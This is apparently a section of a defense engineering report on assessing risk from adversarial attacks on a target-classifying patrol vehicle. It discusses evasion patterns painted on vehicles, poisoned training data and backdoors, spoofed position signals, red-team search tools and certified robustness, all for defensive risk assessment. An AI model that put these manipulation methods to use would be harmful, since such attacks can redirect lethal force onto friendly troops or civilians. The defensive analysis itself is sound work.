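In *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft (2020) asked researchers to register weaknesses in machine learning in the same way, arguing that this would alert manufacturers and give everyone a common name for each problem. They admitted that they did not know how to score such weaknesses, how an organization could scan for them, or how to show that a "patched" model no longer had the weakness and still performed as well as the old one.

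There are precedents for both sides. Researchers copied the model in Proofpoint's email filter and used what they learned to get past the original, a weakness catalogued as CVE-2019-20634. Part of the weakness was conventional, because the product put its scores in message headers, where outsiders could collect them. In the same year as the Microsoft paper, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which publishes warnings about software flaws, issued a single note covering all classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method. The note is accurate, but it applies to nearly every image classifier, so a program office can't use it to decide which one to fix.

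A narrower entry would be more useful for the patrol vehicle, for example that one version of the classifier labels trucks with a certain pattern "enemy" at under 50 meters. Other units could look for the pattern, and the developers could retrain the model on it. But the opponent can calculate another pattern for the retrained model, and the developers would have to retest it on everything else, including mud. The version number is also a less reliable guide to weaknesses than it is for ordinary software. Vassilev and colleagues warn that compressing a model to run on a small device can add weaknesses that the original lacks, so an entry for the laboratory's copy may not describe the one in the vehicle.

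When users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay, the company simply switched it off. Siva Kumar and colleagues point out that this may not be possible for every system, especially models running on devices in the field. An army could order crews to stop using the gun's automatic mode, but only if the unit can manage without it.

The Microsoft group also interviewed 28 organizations, four of them governmental. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 did not secure their machine learning systems. Ten organizations said poisoning was the attack that would hurt them most, two said adversarial examples, and none said physical adversarial examples. (The published counts for all attack types add up to 29, more than the number of organizations, so at least one is wrong.) The researchers suspected that no organization chose physical attacks because none had cars or drones. The results are therefore mostly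 useful as a record of how unprepared commercial security staff were in 2020.

Later studies suggest slow progress. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025), a literature review, reports interviews by Boenisch and colleagues in which almost two thirds of practitioners rated security as important, yet 24% had heard of none of the common attacks. Researchers mostly study evasion, while practitioners worry more about poisoning and model theft. Record-keeping is also weak. In a 2022 study that Appel cites, fewer than half of the models had a model card (a short standard description), and fewer than 20% of the cards had a completed section on risks and limitations. These are civilian figures, and a weapon program may keep better records, but nobody can look up a model's weaknesses in a catalog without knowing which model and data they have.

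MITRE has partly met one of the Microsoft group's requests by maintaining ATLAS, a public collection of attacks on AI systems modeled on its catalog of ordinary hacking techniques. ATLAS can help a security team plan a test, but an attack's inclusion doesn't mean that the weakness it exploits has a fix.

### How far known remedies go

Vassilev and colleagues, writing in March 2025, considered three defenses against evasion promising:

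- Adversarial training (adding altered pictures to the training set) is expensive, besides its cost in accuracy.
- Randomized smoothing adds random noise to an input many times and takes the most common label. It can guarantee that no change below a certain total size alters the result, but only for some pictures. A bold pattern on the side of a truck would probably exceed the limit.
- Formal verification proves mathematically that a model's label stays the same under defined changes. It is costly and does not scale well to large models.

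Researchers concluded that building a model that resists evasion and stays accurate is still an open problem. Detecting adversarial examples is about as hard as classifying them correctly, so an alarm that flags them would not be an easy substitute for such a model.

Protecting the archive from poisoning is ordinary security work, but finding a backdoor afterwards is difficult. Methods that reconstruct the trigger generally assume a fixed pattern, and attackers now use triggers that change position or blend into the image. Vassilev and colleagues also cite a result showing that, without assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. This makes it hard to tell sabotage from accident. A classifier may have learned to associate a shade of dust with the enemy because an opponent arranged it, or because the enemy's trucks happened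 to be dusty.

Vassilev and colleagues still recommend attacking a model before using it, since this testing can close off easy attacks and raise the effort required beyond what an opponent can manage. But a security office that closes a vulnerability only once it is fixed may never close this one. Vassilev and colleagues also write that resistance to such attacks may matter for AI safety, and that adversarial machine learning is not a subset of either security or AI safety.

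### Camouflage, decoys and jamming

Armies already employ specialists in deception. Electronic warfare units disrupt the enemy's use of radar, radio and navigation signals and protect their own side's use of them. Survivability engineers try to keep vehicles and aircraft working despite enemy weapons and countermeasures. Operational testers try out weapons under realistic combat conditions, in which an enemy may hide, jam signals or use decoys.

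The argument that an adversarial pattern is just new camouflage is strong when the pattern is used for concealment. Nobody would report the tires laid on Russian bombers at Engels as a software flaw in a missile, even if they had defeated its image matching. Heat-seeking missiles are a good model of what to expect. Aircraft dropped flares to draw the missiles away, designers built seekers that could tell a flare from an engine, and others then built better flares. Nobody expected a final fix, and that attitude suits a classifier with no complete defense better than the software industry's routine of reporting and patching flaws.

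Adversarial manipulation may differ from camouflage in three ways, some more important than others. One is that the operator may not realize an enemy caused the error, even after recognizing the truck as friendly and stopping the gun. When aircraft drop foil strips that fill a radar screen with false echoes, the crew knows at once that an enemy is interfering. But a wrong label on an otherwise normal picture looks like a glitch, so the crew may not warn anyone.

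Another difference is that one pattern may work on every copy of a model, whereas human lookouts differ in eyesight, experience and suspicion, and some will see through a disguise. Vassilev and colleagues describe "universal" alterations, which fool a model on most images and often work on models with other designs. Yet flares and foil also worked against every seeker or radar of a type, so the difference from older forms of deception is smaller than it sounds. Universal patterns are also harder to make work outdoors, where Shrestha and colleagues' single decal for all vehicles and views had only a fraction of the effect of one made for a particular image.

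The third and most important difference is that the pattern can redirect force. Decoys have long done this by offering the enemy something worthless to hit. In the Second World War, Britain lit decoy fires in open country so that German crews would bomb fields instead of cities. By putting a pattern on a friendly truck, however, the opponent can choose a victim on the gun's own side. Enemy soldiers in stolen uniforms have also caused armies to fire on their own troops, but that depended on frightened people, who could at least ask for a password.

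There is limited evidence that an attacker can control which false identity a system assigns to a real person or object. Vassilev and colleagues describe printed eyeglass frames that made a face recognition system identify the wearer as another person. The frames were tested at close range, and the vehicle trials so far have tested concealment. The attacker also needs access to the friendly truck or to something visible beside it, so the danger is probably greatest around shared roads, depots and repair yards.

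The older disciplines were not set up to look for this kind of harm. A survivability engineer asks whether the patrol vehicle survives the encounter, and it does, undamaged. Electronic warfare staff would look for a transmitter, but this attack uses only paint. Operational testers are better placed because they could drive a painted truck past the camera. However, a test force equipped with nets, smoke and dummy tanks would not have the right pattern to paint. Someone would first have to calculate one for that classifier, which takes machine learning skills and preferably a copy of the model.

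### What each discipline covers

| Manipulation | Security engineering | Electronic warfare, survivability and operational testing | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Strong: controls on access, suppliers and records of origin | Weak: a field test would rarely include the trigger | Altered pictures from public sources, and backdoors that resemble natural features |
| False position signal | Strong where the signal can be authenticated | Strong: detecting, locating and resisting the transmitter | How much the classifier relies on position |
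| Pattern on a friendly vehicle | Partial: guards, vetting and inspection | Partial: tests with known patterns | The classifier's response to patterns nobody has tried |
| Pattern on an enemy vehicle | Weak: mainly keeping the model secret | Strong for familiar camouflage, weaker for calculated patterns | The same response, and any harm to people near a wrongly chosen target |

Most of what remains concerns how the trained model turns a picture and a position into a label. Security engineers protect the model and its data from outsiders, while electronic warfare specialists protect the signals. Neither group has traditionally measured how easily the model can be made to label a friendly truck "enemy" from an accurate picture. The Department of the Air Force's *Systems Security Engineering Cyber Guidebook* gives security engineers a reason to do so, because it treats weapons as cyber-physical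 systems, in which software acts on the physical world. But the guidebook starts from policy on cybersecurity and cyber resilience, so a team that follows it is likely to examine the vehicle's network connections before considering how its paint might affect the label.

Even capable security engineers and electronic warfare specialists can leave a gap in the defense against spoofing. The engineers may authenticate the patrol vehicle's navigation signal, and the specialists may give it a receiver that resists jamming, but an opponent may still get a false position through one time in a thousand. Whether a friendly crew then dies depends on how much weight the classifier gives that position when its other information is unclear, and the model's developers may have chosen that weight without consulting either group.

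## Estimating risk when an opponent chooses the moment

Before an army fields the patrol vehicle, an official has to accept the remaining risk that it will kill a friendly crew. MIL-STD-882E expresses that risk as a combination of severity and probability. Engineers can estimate how often mud causes a wrong label by driving dirty trucks past the camera, but the probability of a painted pattern depends on what an opponent knows, wants and decides to do. Different guesses about the opponent can move the same vehicle's probability level from Remote to Frequent. For software, the standard has a separate method that doesn't need a probability, but none of the tasks it lists expressly requires testing against an opponent.

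### The risk matrix

The patrol vehicle's hazard could kill someone, so it falls in the top severity category, Catastrophic. Critical covers permanent partial disability, injuries that may put three or more people in the hospital, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million. Marginal covers injuries that cause someone to miss at least a day of work or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million, and Negligible covers smaller harm. The Department of Defense combines these categories with probability levels to get a risk level. The percentages below come from an appendix that offers them only as an example.

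| Probability level | Example band | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 10% or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | 1% to under 10% | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | 0.1% to under 1% | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | 0.0001% to under 0.1% | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Under 0.0001% (one in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

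Occasional and Probable each cover a tenfold range of likelihood, but Remote covers a thousandfold range, so one Remote hazard may be hundreds of times as likely as another. Each percentage also needs a stated exposure, such as the life of one vehicle, a number of missile firings or a year of service, because an error that is very rare per encounter may be fairly likely over a vehicle's life.

The department defines probability as an expression of how likely a mishap is, so an informed judgment counts as a probability. Where engineers have no representative data on past mishaps, they choose among verbal descriptions, such as "unlikely, but possible" for the Remote probability level. An engineer who picks that phrase for an attack has still made an estimate, but there is no calculation for others to check.

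### An example with invented numbers

Every number in this example is invented. Suppose a patrol vehicle encounters friendly vehicles 200 times in its life, and the chance of a fatal wrong label without any opponent is one in a million per encounter. The chance of at least one fatal error over the vehicle's life is:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^200 ≈ 0.0002

This is Remote, so the risk is Serious. Now suppose there is also a 5% chance that the vehicle meets a manipulated scene at some point in its life, and a 40% chance that the manipulation then causes a fatal shot. The opponent adds 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02, and the total is:

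1 − (1 − 0.0002) × (1 − 0.02) ≈ 0.02

This is Probable, so the risk is High. The opponent accounts for about 99% of the total, so eliminating every accidental error would hardly change it.

The 5% is the number that engineers know least about. The table shows what happens if it changes and everything else stays the same.

| Chance of meeting a manipulated scene | Lifetime chance of a fatal error | Probability level | Risk level |
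|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.0004 | Remote | Serious |
| 0.5% | 0.0022 | Occasional | High |
| 5% | 0.02 | Probable | High |
| 50% | 0.2 | Frequent | High |

In peacetime, an engineer would struggle to rule out any of these rows. But the decision varies less than the probability, because three of the four rows have the same risk level. The risk becomes High when the total reaches 0.001, at which point the chance of meeting a manipulated scene is about 0.2%. The official therefore only needs to know whether the true chance is above 0.2%, not whether it is 2% or 20%.

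The accidental error rate is uncertain too. In *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a report for the Navy, Kroll and Berzins (2022) argue that a learned component performs worse in the field than in tests because any data set represents the world only partially. If the error rate in the field were ten times the invented one, the lifetime figure would be 0.002, and the risk would be High even without an opponent. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no more than one in a million, testers would need about three million independent encounters without an error.

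### Why past frequency is a poor guide

Engineers can use past corrosion rates to estimate the risk of brake line failure because brake lines don't corrode in response to what mechanics do, and engineers can learn something about one truck's brake line from another's. Attackers do respond to what defenders do, and engineers can't learn about the next attack from the last one.

Suppose the army has 500 patrol vehicles. If each one independently had a 5% chance of meeting a manipulated scene, the army could expect about 10 fatal errors across the fleet, and the actual number would usually be between 4 and 16. But all the vehicles run the same model and face the same opponent. The 5% could instead mean a 5% chance that the opponent finds a working pattern and uses it against the whole fleet. The average is still about 10 fatal errors, but it now combines a 95% chance of almost none with a 5%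 chance of about 200. The matrix gives both situations the same rating, though an official might well accept one and refuse the other. (The army would probably stop using the gun's automatic mode long before the 200th error, provided it realized what was happening.)

A record without attacks can also mislead. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple estimate of the chance of something that has not yet happened, gives 1/(n + 2) after n trials without it. After 1,000 encounters without an attack, the estimate for the next one is about 0.1%, and it falls further with each encounter that passes without one. An opponent who saves the pattern for the first day of a war would attack when this estimate is at its lowest. The absence of attacks might mean that the opponent has no pattern, or that no target has yet been worth revealing it for.

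A successful attack also changes the probability of later ones. If a painted pattern causes a mistaken shot, the opponent knows that the pattern works and can copy it onto other trucks, whereas a mistake caused by mud does not make the next truck more likely to be muddy. The army will react as well, perhaps by retraining the classifier. The rate of attacks could then rise or fall depending on who adapts faster, and a rate measured before the first success would not predict either change.

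### Rating software without a probability

For Department of Defense software, engineers combine severity with the software's degree of control to get a software criticality index from 1 to 5, where 1 requires the most work. The department does not rely on probability alone because it considers the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best" to determine and rules out historical data as a basis for it.

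| Degree of control | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: no planned, safe intervention is possible | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-Autonomous: there is time for a safeguard or operator to intervene | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant Fault Tolerant: someone or something else must complete the command, and there are several independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
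| Influential: the software informs an operator, who need not act to prevent a mishap | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No Safety Impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the level of rigor, meaning the amount of analysis and testing. Index 1 requires all the analyses and tests. Engineers may omit the code analysis at index 2, and both the code and design analyses at index 3. Index 4 requires only safety testing, and index 5 requires nothing further.

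The patrol vehicle's classifier gets index 1 whether or not anyone expects an opponent, so nobody has to guess the 5% figure. If the program skips any of the required work, it must record the software's contribution to risk as High. The program manager then decides whether to pay for the work or ask for formal acceptance of a High risk.

The method assumes that less software control makes a system safer. A simulation described by the Systems Engineering Research Center (2025), a university-based center that works for the Department of Defense, gives some reason to doubt this. Aditya Singh of George Washington University compared ways of dividing control of an unmanned vehicle between people and AI as it crossed a minefield. Crossing times and the number of explosives struck did not change steadily between full human control and full autonomy, and mixed arrangements often had unpredictable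 results. Requiring an operator to approve each shot might therefore lower the index but improve the gun's safety by less than the table implies.

Level of rigor is supposed to raise confidence that software performs as specified, but Kroll and Berzins point out that a learned component has no explicit specification. Its intended behavior is implicit in the training data and objective. When the classifier labels a painted friendly truck "enemy", it violates the general requirement to recognize friends, but the code contains no rule about that pattern for a reviewer to check.

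### Testing without an opponent

The test tasks that the Department of Defense suggests in revision E include failure modes, out-of-bounds inputs, interfaces and repeated testing after changes, but none mentions an opponent. The Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), a guide that programs may tailor, has a more detailed list. For software at the two most demanding levels, testers check the response to abnormal, out-of-bounds and invalid inputs, such as zeros, impossible changes of state and corrupted messages.

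These tests would miss the painted truck, because a photograph of it contains only valid pixel values. They would also miss a false position two kilometers away, because it is still a valid position. The most demanding level requires testers to show that they exercised the code's statements and the conditions that affect each decision. That works well for software full of "if" statements. But a typical image classifier runs much the same calculations on every picture, so a few ordinary pictures could exercise nearly all of its code and reveal very little about what its weights have learned.

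The guide's robustness tests cover conditions that the hazard analysis has identified. Testers therefore have a reason to include a painted truck if engineers list the opponent as a causal factor, but otherwise they can complete every task in the list without trying one.

Ordinary software practice is unlikely to make up for this. The Systems Engineering Research Center describes a study in which Akond Rahman of Auburn University examined 278 open-source projects that train models on labeled data. About three quarters had no test cases, and none explicitly tested for misclassification, which poisoned data can cause. These were not military projects, but a weapon program may well build on open-source software.

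The Army has begun to adapt its criteria for severity, degree of control, level of rigor and the assessment of defects to AI. Mutuel (2024) describes this work at the Army's Aviation and Missile Command in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, and warns that existing hazard analyses may be poorly suited to some uses of AI because those uses are flexible and uncertain.

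After testing, engineers still have to assign a risk level. An appendix to revision E suggests doing so by counting the independent safeguards that remain after a software defect takes effect. For a mishap that could kill, the risk is High with no safeguards, Serious with one, Medium with two and Low with three. The operator's chance to object might count as one safeguard, which would make the patrol vehicle's risk Serious, and an independent radio identification could reduce it to Medium.

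This avoids estimating how likely an attack is, but an attacker may be able to make safeguards fail together that would otherwise fail separately. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the operator misses one wrong label in ten and the radio fails in one encounter in a hundred. By accident, both would fail about once in a thousand. An opponent who jams the radio and waits for dusk, when the operator's picture is poor, can make a double failure far more common. Engineers should count a safeguard only if defeating the others does not make it easier to defeat.

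### Risk given an attack

An alternative is to leave out the opponent's decision and report only the chance of a fatal shot if an attack occurs, which is 40% in the example. Engineers can use this conditional figure to compare designs and set targets. If adding radio identification cuts it to 4%, that attack is a tenth as likely to cause a fatal shot, however often the enemy attempts it. If the chance of meeting a manipulated scene is 5%, the conditional figure must fall below about 1.6% to bring the total risk down to Serious.

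The official cannot determine a risk level from the conditional figure alone. Under the seemingly cautious assumption that an attack is certain, the matrix rates both the original vehicle and the improved one High, and the risk becomes Serious only if fewer than about one attack in 1,250 succeeds. Because this assumption would lead to a High rating for nearly every armed learned component, a program would get little credit for improving one.

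Another option is to report a range. Lance Sherry of George Mason University, whose work the Systems Engineering Research Center also describes, uses interval and Bayesian methods to fill in missing probabilities in fault trees, diagrams that trace a mishap back to combinations of causes. For the patrol vehicle, an interval calculation would give a lifetime risk between 0.0004 and 0.2. That range shows the uncertainty, but the official would still have to choose between Serious and High. A Bayesian calculation would narrow the range by starting from someone's prior belief about the opponent, but with no observed attacks, the result would mostly reflect that belief.

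### Ratings of attacker effort

Security evaluators often rate how hard an attack is instead of how likely it is. The Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, and ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, both include methods for doing this, based on the time, expertise, knowledge of the target, opportunity and equipment an attacker needs. The painted pattern might require several weeks, a machine learning specialist, a model similar to the army's, an hour in the repair yard and some paint.

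Such a rating can help an official see which opponents are capable of the attack and whether a proposed defense would make it too difficult for them. It does not measure whether they would want to carry it out. A state may decide that an attack is worth a year of specialists' time if it expects the attack to win a battle.

The attack also takes much less effort after the first success, because copying a known pattern requires only paint and access. A program should therefore rate the original attack and the copy separately. If it rates only the original, the official may accept a risk that seems limited to advanced states, even though anyone with a photograph of the truck will soon be able to copy the attack.

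### Certified robustness

Tests show only how a model responds to the attacks that someone tried. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated limit can alter a model's label for a particular picture. If f is the model, x the picture and ε the limit, the certificate states that:

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every change δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that the model labels correctly and for which the guarantee holds. For large models, the most common method is randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of the picture. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label appears with probability p, greater than one half, the label is safe from any change whose total size is below:

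R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.84, R is about 0.5. The program estimates p from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

In 2022 Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 71% at that limit on ImageNet, a large standard collection of photographs. The limit is so small that an attacker who changed every value in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels equally could change each one by only about a third of one brightness step out of 255. A painted pattern that covered 2% of the picture and changed each value there by 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, would be about 33 times the limit.

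Guarantees against patches are more relevant to the patrol vehicle. Also in 2022, Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal published PatchCleanser, which covers different parts of a picture in turn and checks whether the label changes. If the label stays correct under every pair of covers, no single patch up to a set size can change the result, wherever it is placed. On ImageNet, the method correctly labeled 83.9% of ordinary pictures and was guaranteed to label 62.1% correctly despite a square patch covering 2% of the picture. If a truck filled a quarter of the picture, such a patch could cover 8% of its visible surface. Later methods have improved on some of these figures, but the guarantee would still not hold if an opponent used a patch larger than the assumed size.

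Within its limit, a certificate is stronger evidence than any test, because it holds even against an opponent more skilled than the testers. But an official can't convert 62.1% into a risk level, because the pictures without a guarantee are not all vulnerable and the share applies in the field only if field pictures resemble the test set. Kroll and Berzins similarly note that guarantees of safe behavior within set bounds rest on assumptions that are hard to validate. A certificate for one picture also guarantees only that the label stays the same, even if the label is wrong, as when the classifier mistakes a muddy truck for an enemy. These certificates don't cover a false position signal or a backdoor from poisoned training data.

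### Modeling the opponent's choice

Game theory treats the likelihood of each attack as the result of the opponent's choices, which depend on the defense. Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using such a model in 2007 to vary the times and places of their checkpoints. A small invented game shows how this could work for the patrol vehicle. Each day, a guard unit can inspect friendly trucks for paint or search for hostile transmitters, and the opponent can paint a truck or broadcast a false position. The table gives the chance that the attack causes a fatal shot for each pair of choices.

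| | Guards inspect trucks | Guards search for transmitters |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent paints a truck | 5% | 40% |
| Opponent broadcasts a false position | 20% | 5% |

If the guards inspect trucks on a share q of days, chosen at random, an attack with paint succeeds with probability 40% − 35% × q and one with a false signal succeeds with probability 5% + 15% × q. Both probabilities are 15.5% when q is 0.7. At any other value of q, the opponent could choose an attack with a higher chance of success.

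The opponent's best reply is to use paint in only 30% of attacks, even though paint works twice as well as a false signal when nobody is looking for it. An analyst relying on records from before the inspections began would probably have expected paint to be the more common choice.

A model like this can help an official decide how to divide limited protection, and it gives an upper bound on the opponent's success if its numbers are right. Those numbers come from the same tests and guesses as before. The model also assumes that the opponent has only these two options and that analysts are right about what it wants. In this simple form, the model does not estimate whether the opponent will attack. Adding that choice would require putting a value on what the opponent gains from a mistaken shot and what it loses by revealing the method.

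### Evidence from red teams

A red team replaces some of these guesses with observations, though the results depend on how the team chooses its attacks. At the Systems Engineering Research Center's workshop, Jon Vigil of OptTek Systems presented Army-sponsored work on software that searches for a model's failures. The software treats the model as a black box and uses earlier results to steer later tests toward unsafe behavior. In examples such as a driving simulator and collision-avoidance systems, this showed where safe behavior ends. Work to extend the method to image models was still under way in 2025.

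The search deliberately favors failures, so its failure rate is not a probability. If 300 of 1,000 such tests cause a wrong label, entering 30% in the risk calculation would be a mistake. But the tests do show that the failures exist and under what conditions, which is enough to justify a design change.

Failed attacks are weaker evidence than successful ones. If a red team makes 60 independent attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate for attempts of that kind could still be almost 5%, at 95% confidence. Showing that fewer than one attack in 1,250 succeeds would take roughly 3,700 consecutive failures. Even then, the result would apply only to opponents no more capable than the red team. A successful attack can be a reason for an official to refuse or restrict a weapon, but officials should be slower to accept a weapon because an attack failed.

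### Accepting a risk that can change

Revision E's risk levels remain in use, and the Department of the Air Force (2026) referred to them in a local safety supplement issued in May. An official choosing a level for the patrol vehicle could reasonably ask for the accidental risk, the risk under a described attack, and the attack likelihood at which the level changes. If intelligence staff cannot say that the true likelihood is below that threshold, High is the safer rating.

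The Department of Defense allows separate risk assessments for particular events, such as tests and fielding, so the official can make a separate decision for each. A trial on a guarded range at home carries little risk of an opponent applying paint, whereas a deployment that relies on shared roads and local repair yards may carry a great deal. Accepting the risk of the trial should not count as accepting the risk of the deployment.

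A risk acceptance can also become outdated without any change to the vehicle. If the military learns that an opponent has captured a patrol vehicle or stolen a copy of its model, that could count as new evidence that requires an official to accept a revised risk. The program could then reassess the risk before the first mistaken shot, but only if the people who receive such intelligence know that a safety rating depends on it.

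## Methods that analyze accident and attack together

An official who accepts the patrol vehicle's risk needs some idea of how likely an attack is, but engineers can do much of the earlier work without knowing this. Several methods start from a loss, such as the death of a friendly crew, and work back to whatever could cause it, so one analysis covers the mud, the paint, the false position signal and the mislabeled pictures. These methods give safety and security engineers a shared problem, but they help less with solving it when the system includes a learned component, because most of them depend on engineers being able to write down what correct behavior is.

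### System-theoretic process analysis

Nancy Leveson of MIT developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to find hazards. She treats an accident as a failure to control the system, which can happen even if every part meets its specification, while older methods mostly trace an accident to a chain of failed parts. In *Systems thinking for safety and security*, Young and Leveson (2013) extended STPA to security as STPA-Sec. They shifted attention from threats to the vulnerable states that threats exploit, and wanted security specialists, operators and subject experts to do the analysis together.

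*Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Leveson, 2020) defines an accident as any undesired or unplanned event that results in a loss, and lets the system's stakeholders decide what counts as a loss. Leveson traces this definition to the US defense industry after the Second World War. The current definition in MIL-STD-882E is narrower because it requires the harm to be unintentional.

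One of her examples is an aircraft's automatic brakes. The hazard is that the aircraft slows too little after landing, which can happen if the brakes do not engage even though the crew armed them. The brakes might not engage if the measured wheel speed briefly drops to zero while the anti-skid system is working, because the controller would then act as if the aircraft had stopped. This much is ordinary safety analysis. To cover security, engineers also ask whether an adversary could inject, fake, alter, intercept or learn the information involved in each scenario. An adversary might fake the wheel speed, delay the reading by flooding the network, or cut power to the sensors.

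For the patrol vehicle, the steps would be:

1. Name the unacceptable losses. The vehicle's gun kills friendly troops or civilians, or the vehicle cannot defend itself.
2. Name the hazardous states. The gun is free to fire at a friendly vehicle, or it cannot fire at an attacker.
3. Draw the control structure. The camera and receiver feed the classifier, the classifier's label goes to the firing software, and the software commands the gun. The operator watches a screen and can stop the shot.
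4. Find the unsafe control actions, meaning commands that could lead to a hazardous state.
5. For each one, ask how an accident or an attack could produce it.

In the fourth step, engineers check each command for four kinds of error:

| Command | Missing | Given when unsafe | Too early or too late | Ended too soon or too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software tells the gun to fire | An attacker approaches and the gun does not fire | The vehicle in view is friendly | The gun fires before the operator has had time to object | Firing continues after the label changes to "friendly" |
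| Operator stops the gun | The vehicle is friendly and the operator does nothing | The vehicle is an attacker | The operator objects after the shot | The operator releases the stop while a friendly vehicle is still in view |

The wrong label could cause the software to command the gun to fire at a friendly vehicle. The false position signal fits the method best, because Leveson lists faking information among the things an adversary can do. The mud also fits, because it resembles her scenario of a wet runway, where the wheels slide and the controller gets a misleading speed reading.

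The painted pattern is easier to miss if a team follows the list literally, because the camera's picture is genuine. To catch it, the analysts have to consider that an opponent can arrange the scene in front of the camera.

If the diagram begins at the camera, it leaves out the mislabeled pictures, which did their damage earlier, during training. To include them, the team would have to add the training process, with the labeling contractor as one of the controllers and test results as feedback. The method allows this, since Leveson counts management and procedures among the causes of losses, but a team working from a drawing of the vehicle would see nothing in it to suggest this step. STPA-Sec can therefore capture all four causes, but it captures the paint and the labels reliably only if someone on the team already knows about such attacks.

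*Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* criticizes STPA-Sec for leaving out security problems that are not also safety problems. Theft of the classifier, for example, causes no immediate injury, but it lets an opponent design a better pattern to fool it. A team can include this problem by listing disclosure of the model as a loss in the first step of the analysis.

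Leveson's best argument for a joint analysis is that one remedy can protect against both accident and attack. The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program by making them spin too fast. She points out that a mechanical speed limiter would have protected them equally well against a malicious command and an operator's mistake. This is right about centrifuges, but the limiter works because speed is a single quantity with a known maximum, and there is no comparable measurement of whether a truck is friendly. The closest equivalent for the patrol vehicle is an independent radio identification that must agree before the gun can fire, but an opponent can jam a radio more easily than disable a mechanical limiter.

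### Trials of the method

According to Leveson, about a hundred comparisons, some of them by companies on their own systems, have all favored the system-theoretic approach over traditional ones. Such a uniform record deserves some caution, particularly because Leveson invented the method and does not describe the individual results. A method that finds more scenarios on paper also does not necessarily prevent more losses.

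The published military applications are mostly worked examples. Span, Mailloux, Mills and Young used STPA-Sec to derive security requirements for an aerial refueling system. A 2021 presentation to the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE) divides the work into three stages. Engineers map losses to hazards and constraints in the conceptual stage, assign responsibilities and control actions in the architectural stage, and work out causal scenarios in the design stage. The presentation offers a streamlined procedure for the design stage. *A Systems Approach for Eliciting (2017)* argues for a related approach centered on the mission, because traditional security analysis focuses on whether a breach is possible and neglects how much it would affect the system's purpose.

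This work suggests that engineers can produce security requirements while a weapon is still a concept, when the design is easy to change. Little public evidence shows that weapons designed this way withstand attacks better, or that anyone has tried the method on a classifier that chooses targets.

### Loss without regard to intent

*Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (Ross, Winstead and McEvilley, 2022), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) guide to system security engineering published as SP 800-160, takes a similar approach. The guide is mainly for civilian federal systems, and its use on national security systems requires approval from the officials responsible for them. It instructs engineers to decide how much a loss matters before they consider how it might happen, how likely it is or whether anyone would intend it. In the guide's example, a driver with a flat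 tire may lose control of the car whether the tire hit a curb, had a manufacturing defect or was slashed.

Engineers look at causes afterwards, and treat accidents, errors, misuse and attacks as a continuum. For the patrol vehicle, they would record the death of a friendly crew once, with one severity, and list all four causes under it.

Ross and colleagues also distinguish between what the designers intended and what the user intended. A car with failed steering no longer does what its designers intended, while a car steered by an attacker no longer does what its driver intends. Both count as losses. The deceived gun is a loss of the second kind, because its software runs as written but the army did not want that shot. Security engineers, too, can therefore define a loss by the intentions of a system's own side, though this does not settle how to read MIL-STD-882E.

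The guide borrows openly from system safety. Ross and colleagues adapted their idea of an "adequately secure" system from NASA's "adequately safe" one, and they modeled their ranking of protective measures on the one in MIL-STD-882E. Applied to the false position signal, the ranking would run as follows:

- Eliminate the weakness by building a classifier that does not use position at all.
- Reduce it by giving position less weight when the picture is unclear.
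- Add a device, such as a radio identification that must agree before the gun can fire.
- Warn the operator when the navigation sensors disagree.
- Train crews to distrust the label in areas where false signals are common.

The top choice has a drawback, because position may help the classifier recognize a muddy truck. Engineers would see this trade-off only if they considered mud and false signals together.

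One of the guide's basic principles, "mediated access," fits a learned component badly. It requires explicit rules to control who or what may act on each part of a system. Ross and colleagues write that without it there is no basis for claiming that a system is secure. The principle works for a picture archive or a software update port, but a camera has to accept light from whatever is in front of it, so access rules cannot block a pattern that an attacker paints on an object. Read strictly, the principle would mean that no weapon that selects targets by camera could be called secure.

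The guide also advises engineers to prepare for what can happen instead of what is likely, which spares them an early guess about the opponent. It then recommends improving security until a further step would require a disproportionate sacrifice in cost, schedule or performance. Judging what is disproportionate is hard without some idea of how likely the attack is, so engineers may still have to make that guess later.

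*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin et al., 2025), from the Pentagon's AI office, also treats accident and attack together. It adapts MIL-STD-882E's definition of a mishap for AI by dropping the word "unintentional". It defines a mishap as an event that results in harm, and harm as any undesirable impact on people, property, the environment, society or the mission. Adversarial threats count as an external cause of risk. The deceived gun clearly falls under this definition, but so does a missile wasted on a decoy in an empty field, since that harms the mission. A safety office that adopted this definition would therefore become responsible for many ordinary combat failures.

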